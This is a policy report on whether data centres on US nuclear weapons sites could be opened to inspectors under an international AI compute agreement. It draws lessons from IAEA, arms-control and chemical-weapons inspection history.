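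Others besides the president would also need persuading. Daley recalls that in the test-ban talks of early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, and opponents of a ban could always find a reason to ask for more certainty. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors. If an AI agreement depended on a short political opening, officials could spend much of it arguing over roads and sight lines.

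Scher and Thiergart estimate that governments with enough political will could implement a rule against co-location in one to two years. That seems reasonable for data centres that have not been built. Moving several hundred thousand installed chips, with their power plants and cooling, would probably take longer.

### Is a known site easier to watch?

Verification researchers worry more about hidden data centres than well-known ones, and the campuses on nuclear land are already well known. Scher and Thiergart favour gathering AI chips into fewer, larger sites so that inspectors have fewer buildings to cover. They also think that searching for secret data centres is generally less reliable than tracking the chips themselves, but that it may work for very large ones, with more than 50,000 chips, and a gigawatt campus is well above that size.

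The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* used satellite images to examine one data centre in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, and found inconsistencies between commercial announcements and activity on the ground. A rival could use similar images to estimate how much cooling and power-generating equipment a closed campus had, and from that, its maximum computing capacity.

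It is useful to know the maximum amount of computing a site could do, which would be impossible for a secret data centre. But satellites cannot show what the chips are computing, so knowing where a site is solves only the problem of undeclared locations. A known 1-gigawatt site closed to inspectors could do a hundred times as much undetected computing as a hidden 10-megawatt site.

CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank on defence policy, urged the Energy Department to keep offering land for AI infrastructure and to put security first when choosing sites. Verification needs some of the same protection, because a registry of chips is useless if people can steal them. But fences, guards and locked loading bays work just as well in an industrial park, so an operator doesn't need a site next to a plutonium vault to have them.

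### Does it matter if most AI compute is elsewhere?

The 670,000 chips in the Savannah River example are about 3% of the 20.2 million leading AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten counted worldwide. The share would be smaller by the time the campus opened, since manufacturers keep making more chips. A gap of this size might seem tolerable if inspectors could see the other 97%.

An agreement could serve some purposes without inspectors entering restricted sites. The nuclear deal with Iran provided for thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman argue that critics of this gap overlooked that Iran might have found a deal covering the bases too dangerous to accept, and that imperfect monitoring might have been enough. If the United States and China wanted only a rough idea of each other's computing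 capacity, they could likewise leave a closed campus of known size uninspected.

Closed sites would be a bigger problem for a limit on training runs, because compute accounting works only if the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. A closed 1-gigawatt campus would leave 480 million chip-hours unexplained every month, enough for nearly 70 runs at the EU's threshold, and checks at other sites would not reduce that number.

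Exempting the largest sites would be especially awkward because an inspection agreement might focus on them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends that inspectors visit only the largest clusters of chips, using methods that protect trade secrets. It notes that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. An agreement that followed this advice would make Piketon a high priority for inspection and leave out most smaller data centres.

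How much a closed campus would harm verification therefore depends on how strict the agreement is. If the agreement only required countries to declare runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, China might tolerate one closed American campus in return for one of its own, since each could complete at most seven such runs a month. Under the proposed ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a cautious government would have to assume that a closed campus could commit up to 23 violations a day.

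## When have foreign inspectors worked inside secret nuclear and weapons sites?

Foreign inspectors have visited two, and almost certainly three, of the places that the United States later offered or chose for data centres. From the 1990s until 2009, the IAEA checked bomb-grade uranium at Y-12, the plant in Oak Ridge that makes uranium parts for nuclear weapons. In 2020 it was still inspecting the plutonium vault at Savannah River. It almost certainly visited a centrifuge plant at Portsmouth in the 1980s.

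In every case, the inspectors saw only a small part of the site, and the two sides had to agree beforehand which part. They sometimes agreed within a year, but in other cases they were still working on an agreement when political conditions changed.

### Surplus bomb material

In 1993 President Clinton announced that the United States would put nuclear material it no longer needed for defence under IAEA safeguards. The offer covered 10 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 2 tonnes of plutonium (Shea, *The Trilateral Initiative*), enough for several hundred bombs. The agency had not selected any American facility for inspection since 1990, because it was short of money. It resumed inspections in 1994 at American expense, according to the Pentagon's treaty summary, *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*.

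White-Horton and Lane, in *IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US*, trace what happened at each site.

| Site | Weapons or military role | Material inspected | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y-12, Oak Ridge | Makes uranium parts for weapons | Highly enriched uranium | Last inspection April 2009; off the eligible list in 2010 |
| Hanford, Washington | Made plutonium | Plutonium, later moved to Savannah River | Last inspection September 2007; off the list in 2010 |
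| Rocky Flats, Colorado | Made plutonium parts for weapons | Plutonium, later moved to Savannah River | Last shipment left in December 2002; site closed and off the list |
| Lynchburg, Virginia | Makes reactor fuel for the US Navy | Highly enriched uranium | 50 tonnes diluted by June 2006; off the list |
| K-Area, Savannah River | Former weapons-material reactor | Plutonium from Rocky Flats and Hanford | Still under inspection in 2020 |

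The Pentagon's summary lists the K-Area material as uranium, but White-Horton and Lane are probably right that it is plutonium, since they trace the shipments from site to site.

The United States opened only specific storage vaults. An inspector at Y-12 could check the uranium in one vault but had no right to see the workshops where people handled weapon parts. Inside the vault, the IAEA used its ordinary accounting methods, which let inspectors measure every nuclear property of the material, including its impurities. The United States therefore presumably offered only material whose shape and composition revealed nothing secret.

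In the mid-2000s, inspectors visited four sites every month. White-Horton and Lane count more than 600 inspections at five sites between 1994 and about 2017, compared with 209 at all American facilities from 1981 to 1990. About three-quarters of the IAEA's inspections in the United States have therefore taken place at sites connected with weapons or naval fuel rather than at civil power stations.

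The paperwork was routine by then. Each month the American mission in Vienna told Oak Ridge National Laboratory which inspectors were coming to K-Area and when. The laboratory alerted the site and confirmed that each inspector had American approval and up-to-date security checks, which the Energy Department usually renewed every quarter. Inspectors whom the United States had already vetted could then get in quickly. The same system would suit a scheduled chip count in a data centre at Savannah River, but it would be less useful for a surprise visit because the site learns the date in advance.

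The Lynchburg plant is the closest parallel to a data centre that does both commercial and classified work. A private company ran the plant, which made fuel for warships, and the IAEA still inspected surplus uranium there, including some that the United States had removed from Kazakhstan. The company could keep the inspected uranium separate from the naval work because uranium stays where people put it, whereas a computing job can move to another hall in seconds.

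The first of these inspections took place about a year after Clinton's announcement. The United States could move that quickly because the voluntary offer already let it choose what to show and withdraw the material at will. The vault inspections are good evidence that foreigners can work safely on a weapons site, but the inspectors never had to follow up a suspicion in a building that the host wanted to keep closed.

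South Africa allowed much more after it gave up its nuclear weapons. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) reports that the government granted the IAEA access "any time, anywhere", and that inspectors reconstructed the history of the whole programme. A government with no weapons programme left has fewer secrets to protect. This applies only partly to Portsmouth and Paducah, where the US enrichment plants have shut but the enrichment methods remain classified.

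### Short-notice visits to centrifuge halls

Centrifuge plants posed a harder problem, because inspectors needed to enter the room containing the secret technology. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, and a bomb needs far more. An enrichment plant turns the uranium into a gas and passes it through cascades, which are rows of fast-spinning centrifuges that each raise the proportion slightly. The centrifuges' design is a commercial secret and would also help anyone who wanted to build a bomb programme.

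An operator could make bomb material in a civil plant by changing how the centrifuges are connected or by feeding in undeclared uranium. According to *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009), the IAEA aims to detect the production and diversion of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20% or more) within a month. For uranium below that level, it aims to detect the loss of 75 kilograms of uranium-235 within a year.

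An IAEA veteran interviewed in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* recalls that the Dutch uranium enrichment plant at Almelo turned inspectors away from its cascade hall. He says they could work outside the hall, but from there they could not give any assurance that the plant was staying within its declared enrichment level.

Governments and inspectorates argued about access for more than a decade. In November 1980 the six countries with centrifuge technology (Australia, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, the United States and West Germany) began the Hexapartite Safeguards Project with the IAEA and Euratom, the European Community's nuclear inspectorate. They reached agreement in February 1983.

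*The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) uses released government papers to show that even Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, which shared an enrichment programme, struggled to agree on a common position on safeguards. By late 1981 the British and West Germans feared that the Dutch would settle terms for Almelo without them. The wider group also disagreed about whether safeguards should be used to look for undeclared material at all, but they left that question unsettled and agreed on practical measures.

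Menzel's *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* describes the solution as "limited-frequency unannounced access". Inspectors could enter the cascade hall without warning, but only a limited number of times, and they did the rest of their work outside it. The operator had to be ready for a visit at any time, while the limit gave inspectors fewer chances to study the centrifuges.

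Surprise visits are harder to evade than scheduled ones. Suppose inspectors may make 12 visits a year, and a cheating government needs 20 days to make bomb material and put the pipes back. If the visits come on fixed dates a month apart, the government can start after one and finish before the next. If they come on random days, the chance that at least one falls within the 20 days is 1 − (345/365)¹², or about 49%. Many governments would hesitate to take that risk, particularly since the inspectors could also notice altered pipework on a later visit.

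Once inside, inspectors did not need to know exactly what the plant was making. *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades* describes a "go/no-go" test, which shows only whether the gas is below 20% enrichment. Plants making 4% and 5% fuel would get the same result, so the customer's order stayed private. The test did not involve the speed or construction of the centrifuges.

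The project has a direct link with the OpenAI site because American experts used the Portsmouth centrifuge plant as their worked example in a paper for the talks, comparing different degrees of access to its process buildings. White-Horton and Lane record that the IAEA inspected one American centrifuge plant between 1981 and 1990. They do not name it, but it was almost certainly Portsmouth. The inspections cannot have lasted long, since the plant was on the eligible list for only two years.

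Britain, another nuclear-weapon state, had also opened its centrifuge plants at Capenhurst to IAEA inspection by December 1984, according to Hansard (1984), the record of the British parliament. A minister later told parliament that British facilities had never refused entry to safeguards inspectors, although the government had told the inspectors that some areas were closed to regular access for national security reasons (Hansard's *civil nuclear materials safeguards*). The IAEA inspected a commercial centrifuge plant in New Mexico in 2014 and 2015.

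### A measurement that shows only pass or fail

Inspectors could use ordinary measurements on the weapons material in the American vaults. These measurements are unsuitable for parts taken straight from warheads, because the parts' mass, shape and exact composition can reveal how the weapon works. Turning the parts into plain metal or oxide removes the secrets but can take decades and cost billions of dollars, so Russia and the United States wanted a way for the IAEA to check them before conversion.

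The United States, Russia and the IAEA launched the Trilateral Initiative on 17 September 1996, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Progress Report on IAEA-US-Russia Trilateral Initiative* (1997). Thomas Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the initiative throughout, describes the technical work in detail in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001). The experts first looked for an instrument that could measure a warhead part without revealing anything secret, but every method they considered could expose weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data.

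They decided to use an information barrier, which lets the instrument collect the secret data but keeps the inspectors from seeing it. The part would sit in a sealed container inside a shielded measuring system. A computer in the system would compare the readings with limits that both sides knew, and the inspectors would see only whether the part had passed.

For plutonium, the system asked three things:

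- Is plutonium present?
- Is there at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, as in American and Russian weapons?
- Is the mass above a minimum agreed for that facility?

It answered them by measuring the gamma rays and neutrons that plutonium gives off. Suppose a part contains 3 kilograms of plutonium, of which 93% is plutonium-239 and 6% is plutonium-240. The ratio is 15.5 to 1, so the part passes the second test. If the agreed minimum is 1 kilogram, it passes the third as well. The inspectors learn that the container holds more than a kilogram of weapons-grade plutonium, but not whether it holds 1.1 kilograms or 3.

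To protect its secrets, the host country would build the box and certify that it could not leak them. A watchdog circuit would shut the box down if anyone opened it. Inspectors would worry that the box might give false results, so they would test it with reference samples of plutonium, some of which should pass and some of which should fail. This would expose a box that always gave the same answer, but the host might design one that worked correctly with reference samples and gave false results for real parts. Shea wrote in 2001 that proving the equipment can be trusted, which specialists call authentication, remained "the most challenging IAEA task".

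The parties also considered confirming that each item was a warhead or a particular part of one, but decided that this would raise much greater security problems. Instead, they accepted classified items without establishing where in a weapon they came from. In principle, a country could have submitted weapons-grade plutonium that had never been in a warhead, but it would still have given up the plutonium, which was the main purpose.

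Their working standard was to detect a country taking back about 1% of the monitored stock, which they thought might signal a strategic change. They never formally adopted the figure, but they used it to decide how many containers inspectors should check.

The group also designed a way to track the material through a plant that turned warhead parts into ordinary plutonium. Inspectors would check the sealed containers going in, use normal methods to measure the plutonium coming out, and watch the perimeter for any other way in or out. Once a year they would enter under managed access to make sure no parts were piling up inside. The group thought this would be practical only if both sides agreed on the architectural plans before construction.

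### What the Trilateral Initiative left undone

According to Shea's account of the legal work, the voluntary offer was unsuitable for disarmament because it included a right to withdraw material. It also required declarations that neither country could lawfully make. Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars nuclear-weapon states from helping others to acquire nuclear weapons, and a full description of a warhead part could give such help.

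According to Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, the negotiators therefore wrote a new model agreement, mostly between 1999 and 2001. Each country would choose what to submit but could not reverse that choice, and inspections would be compulsory. These terms are much stricter than those of the American eligible facilities list, although the agreement protects more sensitive objects.

By November 2001 the United States and Russia were close to accepting the model. They had two sites in mind for it, a store at Mayak in Russia and the K-Area vault at Savannah River. The United States had put K-Area under the voluntary offer and said it would switch to the new terms once they took effect, but they never did. The Bush and Putin governments were less interested than their predecessors, a separate agreement on disposing of plutonium had drawn attention away, and the parties closed the initiative in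 September 2002 after six years. No country has placed a warhead part under IAEA inspection through the initiative.

The parties called the initiative a success, and their final report found "no technical problem" that would prevent the IAEA from doing the job. That is hard to reconcile with Shea's description of authentication a year earlier, and Mayhew and colleagues list authentication among the questions the initiative never resolved. They also note that it developed methods only for plutonium and left uranium for later. The parties also had not agreed on who would pay.

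The technical work continued despite the politics, and scientists built a prototype of the plutonium system and demonstrated it in 2009. Britain and Norway worked from 2007 to 2015 on how inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons could check the dismantling of a warhead, and later joined the United States and Sweden in further exercises. These projects show that the procedures can work between friendly governments. Rival governments would have more reason to build equipment that gives false readings and to suspect each other of doing so.

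### Watching the factory gate

The United States and the Soviet Union verified one limit without going inside the factory. Their 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. A Soviet factory at Votkinsk had assembled one of these, the SS-20, and went on making the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two looked alike, so American inspectors kept a permanent post at the gates and checked vehicles large enough to carry an SS-20. Soviet inspectors did the same at Magna in Utah, outside a plant that had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II.

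The monitoring lasted until 2001. Each side learned what was leaving the other's factory without seeing the production lines or the design of the permitted missile. The START I treaty of 1991 also let inspectors watch the perimeters of plants that made intercontinental missiles. Its inspection protocol was 74 pages long.

The size threshold was easy to set because a missile is enormous. Inspectors did not need to look inside a van that was too short to hold one. Mayhew and colleagues think the same measure could in theory apply to any facility, but the burden on the host depends on the size of what the inspectors are looking for. The boot of a car could hold dozens of AI chips, so guards at a data centre gate would have to search nearly everything, including the toolboxes of maintenance staff.

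### What would carry over to AI chips?

Counting chips is close to what the IAEA did in the vaults. Inspectors could visit a hall on a nuclear site every month, check serial numbers against the declaration and seal the racks. Escorts could take them along a fixed route, as at K-Area, and the chips would contain no weapon secrets if the hall did only commercial work. The Energy Department has already arranged similar inspections for plutonium at Savannah River, so it would have little reason to say that inspecting chips there was impossible.

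The tolerances would need to be tighter than the Trilateral standard of 1%, though. On a 1-gigawatt campus, 1% of the chips would be about 6,700 H100s. An operator who moved them to a hidden building could use them to complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in 43 days. If an agreement covered runs of that size, inspectors would have to detect smaller losses, which means checking more chips on each visit.

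Surprise visits also carry over only partly from enrichment plants to data centres. Twelve random visits a year would have a 63% chance of catching a 29-day training run in progress. If a whole 1-gigawatt campus did the same run in ten hours, the chance would be little more than 1%. Even during the run, an inspector would see the same racks and cables as on any other day, whereas at an enrichment plant inspectors can see that pipes have been rearranged. Unannounced visits to data centres would mainly help inspectors catch hidden or substituted chips.

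The information barrier looks more promising at first. A security official might accept a device that monitored a data centre's work and reported only whether any training run had exceeded the limit. Inspectors could test it with known jobs, some over the limit and some under, as the IAEA planned to do with reference plutonium. The barrier would protect the model and the customer's data as it protected the warhead part.

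But a barrier hides the details of a measurement that experts already know how to make. Plutonium gives off gamma rays at fixed energies, which no government can change. A training run has no such signature, because its power use and network traffic depend on software that the operator can rewrite. A device that correctly classified last year's jobs might therefore miss one designed to fool it. The closest equivalent is re-running part of a job in a data centre that both sides trust, but that tests only the jobs that the operator declares.

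Authentication would be at least as difficult as it was for the IAEA. A plutonium measuring system does one fixed task on objects that arrive one at a time. A system for checking AI work would contain advanced chips and a lot of software, and it would need updates as training methods changed. Inspectors would have to test the equipment again after each update, because the host would have had another chance to hide something in it.

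## When has official secrecy stopped or narrowed an inspection?

Inspectors entered Y-12 and Savannah River but saw only what the United States had agreed to show them. Elsewhere, inspectors have waited years for access, arrived to find empty buildings, or never gained entry.

### Three inspections or seven

From 1958 to 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments outside a country could detect explosions in the air or the sea, but a small underground test could look like an earthquake on a seismograph. The Western governments therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union maintained that equipment outside its borders was enough, according to ADST (2016), an archive of American diplomats' recollections. The Western governments replied that a ban without strict checks would set a bad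 precedent for later agreements.

The United States and the Soviet Union came closer to agreeing on inspections for a nuclear test ban than the outcome suggests. A chronology in TIME says that in 1960 the United States suggested 20 inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. Moscow withdrew its offer in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven and the Soviets were again willing to consider two or three. *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a press report in Papers Past, reported that in April the United States and Britain proposed 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year. The State Department still told its ambassador to say, if asked, that it had never meant to suggest it would accept only two to four (Office of the Historian, *Telegram From the Department of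 State to the Embassy*).

Suppose, as an invented example, that instruments record 50 unexplained tremors in a year and ten of them are secret tests. Inspectors who visit three at random have a 50% chance of finding at least one test. With seven visits, the chance is 81%. The extra visits are clearly worth having, but a government cannot calculate whether 50% is too low or 81% is high enough. The Kennedy administration disagreed internally about how many visits it needed, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Outside critics thought better seismology had already made the American demand unnecessary, as The Harvard Crimson reported that March.

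In July 1963 Khrushchev signalled that he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. Leaving those tests out removed the need for inspectors, and the three governments finished the treaty within weeks. The superpowers then moved their testing underground, where it became routine, according to the National Security Archive. Governments did not agree on a treaty banning all nuclear tests until 1996, and it has still not come into force.

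An AI agreement could shrink in the same way. If the United States and China could not agree on terms of entry to restricted sites, they might limit only what they can check using satellites and chip sales records, such as the number and size of large data centres. Training runs inside those buildings would be left out, just as underground tests were.

### Sites called military or sovereign

North Korea's safeguards agreement with the IAEA came into force in 1992. The government declared that it had separated plutonium only once, producing about 90 grams, but samples that inspectors took at its Yongbyon nuclear complex suggested it had done so several times. The IAEA could not tell whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. Waste from plutonium separation would have helped, since its composition reflects what has been processed, and American satellite images showed two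 places nearby that looked like waste stores.

In February 1993 the IAEA formally asked to visit both sites under its power of special inspection. The Pentagon's summary of the *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* explains that this power applies anywhere in a non-nuclear state when routine inspections have not given the agency enough information. North Korea replied that the sites were military and had nothing to do with nuclear work, and it objected to the agency's use of American intelligence. The IAEA's board gave North Korea a month to comply. About two weeks later the country announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

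North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in June 1993, but the special inspection of the two sites never took place. In 1994 it unloaded the fuel from its reactor without letting inspectors preserve the evidence they needed, which destroyed another record of how much plutonium it might have made. A deal with the United States that October postponed the question of the two sites until two new power reactors were well under way. The deal collapsed in 2002, before construction reached that stage, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. For eight years inspectors had been able to confirm that the known plants at Yongbyon were shut, but they could not find out what had happened there before 1992.

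Iraq had much less legal room to refuse. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and to let inspectors go anywhere. In autumn 1997, after more than six years of inspections, Iraq announced that "presidential" sites were closed to inspectors on grounds of sovereignty. UN surveyors later mapped eight of these sites, which contained more than 1,000 buildings.

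UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan flew to Baghdad as the United States threatened air strikes, and signed a memorandum on access on 23 February 1998. Iraq repeated its promise of unrestricted access, but senior diplomats would accompany the inspectors at the eight sites under special procedures. The first visits began about a month later. The inspectors found no banned weapons, and at most of the sites they found no documents or computers. Iraqi officials said they had cleared the buildings in case of bombing. That may have been the reason, but with the buildings cleared, the inspectors could learn little about what had been there six months earlier.

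Iraq stopped cooperating later that year, and the inspectors left in December, shortly before American and British air strikes. They returned in November 2002 under a resolution that cancelled the special treatment of presidential sites. After the invasion of 2003, American investigators found no weapons stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed nearly all of them in 1991, so outsiders who had taken the restrictions on access as evidence of hidden weapons were wrong. The secrecy mostly protected other things, including Saddam Hussein's personal safety. He also had some reason to fear spying, since American intelligence had used the UN inspections to eavesdrop on his security services.

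Inspectors waited longest for an answer in the dispute over Parchin, a large military complex southeast of Tehran where Iran makes explosives. IAEA inspectors visited twice in 2005, took samples from buildings they had chosen and found nothing suspicious. In November 2011 the agency reported intelligence that Iran had installed a steel chamber there in about 2000 for explosives tests relevant to nuclear weapons. The chamber was supposedly in a part of the complex the inspectors had not visited.

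In early 2012, the IAEA asked for access to a building at Parchin in Iran. Iran answered that Parchin was a conventional military site, that inspectors had already been there twice, and that the two sides should first agree on procedures for the whole investigation. During the dispute, satellite images showed Iran demolishing nearby structures, removing soil and laying asphalt. The IAEA warned that this work had seriously damaged its ability to check the site.

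Iran allowed sampling in September 2015, more than three and a half years after the request. Iranian technicians took the samples while the IAEA monitored them, which critics compared to letting a suspect collect the evidence. The chamber was not there, and may never have been. The laboratory found two particles of processed natural uranium, too few to prove that anyone had used nuclear material in the building. The IAEA also concluded that the evidence did not support Iran's claim that it had used the building to store chemicals.

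Parchin was a partial success because some physical evidence survived years of demolition and paving. A training run would leave much less behind. The operator could delete the logs and copy the finished model to another site, and the chips would look the same as before. If access to a data centre took as long as it did at Parchin, inspectors would probably learn only what hardware was there on the day they arrived.

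### Challenge inspections

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, tried to prevent such delays by writing time limits into the treaty. Any member may demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any suspect site, declared or undeclared, in another member's territory. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) would carry it out. Its governing council can stop a request it considers frivolous or abusive, but only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The inspected state has no right to refuse, whatever the location, according to the OPCW's *Three Types of Inspections*.

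According to *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the time limits depend on whether the state has already declared the site.

| Stage | Undeclared site | Most declared sites |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before inspectors reach the country | At least 12 hours | At least 12 hours |
| Journey to the edge of the site | Within 36 hours of arrival in the country | Within 24 hours of arrival in the country |
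| Argument over the boundary | Up to 72 hours once there | None, if the request stays inside the declared boundary |
| Entry | Within 108 hours of arrival in the country | After a briefing and planning of no more than 3 hours |

A host that used all the time allowed could therefore keep inspectors out of a declared site for about 27 hours after they landed, and out of an undeclared one for four and a half days. Even the longer delay may be tolerable for chemical weapons inspections, because a factory is hard to clean completely. But a 1-gigawatt AI campus could in theory complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 103 hours, so an operator at an undeclared site could start one when the inspectors landed and finish before they were let in.

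Inspectors may watch the exits while they wait. They can search lorries leaving the site, but the treaty exempts staff and their private cars. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002), a report on a workshop of 28 experts, describes a trial inspection at a chemical plant where dozens of vehicles left during a shift change. The inspectors concentrated on tankers and trucks carrying drums. The exemption for private cars would be a serious gap in an inspection for AI chips, which fit easily in a car boot.

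Once inside, inspectors work under managed access. The host may cover equipment, including computers, and log off its systems, much as the United States may during IAEA visits. But it must make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that the hidden items are unrelated to the suspicion. It may take steps to protect national security, but not to conceal a violation. The American safeguards exclusion includes no duty to offer an alternative, and an AI agreement would benefit from one. For example, an operator who covered the screens in one hall might have to show that the hall's power and network connections could not support a large training run.

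Hosts can also ask inspectors to choose rooms at random. In the workshop's fictional case, the inspectors could enter five of a laboratory's 15 rooms. If one room held something forbidden, they would have a one-in-three chance of picking it. If three rooms did, the chance of picking at least one would be 74%. Some experts thought the method was wrong for a laboratory, because its rooms are used for different things. It works best for identical spaces such as storage bunkers, so it would suit the halls of a data centre fairly well.

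The experts at the workshop were not very impressed with managed access overall. Only the inspected state asks for it, and it offers inspectors few benefits. Software that hides the results of chemical tests can be set to show only yes or no, but then the analyst cannot tell whether the machine is working. Inspectors would have a similar problem with a sealed device that showed only whether a training run was too large.

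British officials ran trial inspections at government sites and concluded that, with careful preparation, they could provide some form of access to any building, however sensitive. In trials at American military sites, by contrast, hosts tended to make their opening briefings as uninformative as possible. Both countries were rehearsing under the same treaty, so much of the difference must have come from habit.

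### The president's right to refuse

American law goes further than managed access. Section 6727 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code, which Congress passed in 1998 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention, lets the president refuse an inspection of "any facility in the United States" if the inspection may threaten national security interests. The convention does not give states this right, and on the OPCW's reading, a president who stopped a challenge inspection this way would break the convention even though American law allows it.

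Critics of the provision mainly worry that any other member could pass the same law. The United States would then be poorly placed to complain if that country turned inspectors away from a suspected weapons factory. Each leader alone would decide what national security required, so nobody else could tell whether a refusal was honest.

The critics of the provision have the better argument, at least as long as it covers every facility in the country and does not require the president to offer another way of answering the suspicion. The convention already protects secret sites through managed access, and if the British trials are a fair guide, the United States should rarely need to refuse an inspection outright. The provision still has a reasonable defence, since it requires any refusal to be "consistent with the objective of eliminating chemical weapons" and leaves the decision to the president,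 who would face diplomatic consequences for refusing. A country with thousands of secret sites might also want a last resort in case a rival used a false accusation to get into one of them.

Private owners can cause delays too. If a site's owner refuses a challenge inspection, the government must get a criminal search warrant from a judge by presenting evidence of probable cause that someone has broken the law. The accusing state may have that evidence but be unwilling to reveal how it got it. If a site has several owners and all refuse, the government needs a separate warrant for each, according to Tucker. A similar rule for AI inspections could be awkward at Piketon, where the campus spans federal and private land and the developer and tenant are different companies.

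No president has had to decide whether to refuse a challenge inspection, because no country has ever requested one, despite many accusations of violations. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirmed that no member had made a request between 1997 and July 2025. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention, and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantanamo Bay, but neither case led to a request.

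Governments hesitate to request a challenge inspection because it may expose their intelligence sources or provoke a counter-challenge, and may well find nothing. The experts at the 2002 workshop thought that a country with filled chemical weapons in a building would almost certainly refuse entry, because refusing would do it less harm than being caught. At best, they hoped inspectors would find indirect evidence, a "whiff of cordite".

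Members have used milder procedures instead. In March 2026 France joined a request for clarification, which the accused state should answer within ten days (OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524*, 2026). In November Britain accused Russia of using riot control agents as a weapon in Ukraine and called for the OPCW to identify those responsible (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*).

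Long disuse also has practical effects. In May 2025, 51 members had still not told the OPCW where its inspectors should enter their countries, and 20 had given incomplete information about visas or none at all. Waiting for a visa could prevent inspectors from using their right to inspect at 12 hours' notice.

### What the successful inspections had that these lacked

At K-Area and Y-12, the United States and the IAEA agreed which vault would be open to inspection before the first inspector arrived. Iraq began designating sites as presidential when inspectors were already trying to enter them, and North Korea called the two waste sites military only once the IAEA was asking about them. Everyone agreed that Parchin was a military site, but Iran and the IAEA had no agreed procedure for inspecting one, so they had to negotiate it while the evidence was disappearing.

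The host's motives probably mattered more than the site's status. South Africa wanted other countries to believe it had given up its bombs and opened its sites, while North Korea had something to hide. Iraq wanted the UN to lift sanctions but also wanted Iran to think it might still have banned weapons. An American government might have similarly mixed motives about AI, wanting China to believe it was keeping to a limit on training runs but also wanting to leave China unsure how much computing served the armed forces.

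Deadlines had opposite effects in two of the cases. In July 2015 Iran and the IAEA agreed on a timetable for closing the nuclear investigation. Iran had a great deal to gain by meeting it, because it could not get sanctions relief until it had done its part. Sampling at Parchin followed in about ten weeks, after more than three years of deadlock. North Korea, which was being asked to help prove that it had lied, faced a one-month deadline and responded by announcing that it would leave the treaty.

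The comparison is imperfect because the United States chose vaults it could safely show, whereas inspectors picked sites they found suspicious in North Korea, Iraq and Iran. The successful visits might therefore have gone well even with worse preparation, and even the best preparation might not have opened the North Korean waste sites.

A government can settle a site's status years before anyone becomes suspicious of it, which is much easier than changing a rival's motives during a crisis. The United States has not done this for the data centres on its nuclear land. The energy secretary could designate one as a critical defense facility long after it opened. If that happened after China had asked to inspect the building, Chinese officials would probably suspect that the designation was an excuse to keep them out, even if the only reason for it was the electricity supply.

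## What would keep a data centre on nuclear land open to inspection?

A separate access road costs little to build while a plot is empty, but a great deal once the site holds a gigawatt of computers and a gas plant. An inspection clause is easy to add to a draft lease, but once the lease is signed, the tenant can ask for something in return for agreeing to it. Officials can leave other precautions, such as covering screens, until the day before a visit.

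Changes cost least before a site's layout is final, and that period is short. In its Oak Ridge invitation, the Department of Energy expected developers to spend six to 18 months on permits, finance and design, then one to two years on construction, and to operate for ten years or more. The NNSA chose Amentum for Savannah River in July 2026, so on a similar timetable the layout there would be final by January 2028. Bidding has closed at all four shortlisted sites. The last deadline, for Paducah, was 30 January 2026, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Officials have already picked developers for Savannah River and Paducah, so they would have to raise inspection with those developers.

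### Before construction

Like Scher and Thiergart, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative advises states to keep AI infrastructure away from places too sensitive for inspectors. It adds that someone who walks past a rack of AI chips learns very little, whereas a glance at an advanced weapon or a factory machine can reveal a lot. This makes AI hardware unusually easy to show to a rival, but a state loses that advantage if it puts the hardware beside something it cannot let the rival see. The initiative accepts that some AI infrastructure may inevitably be near sensitive sites.

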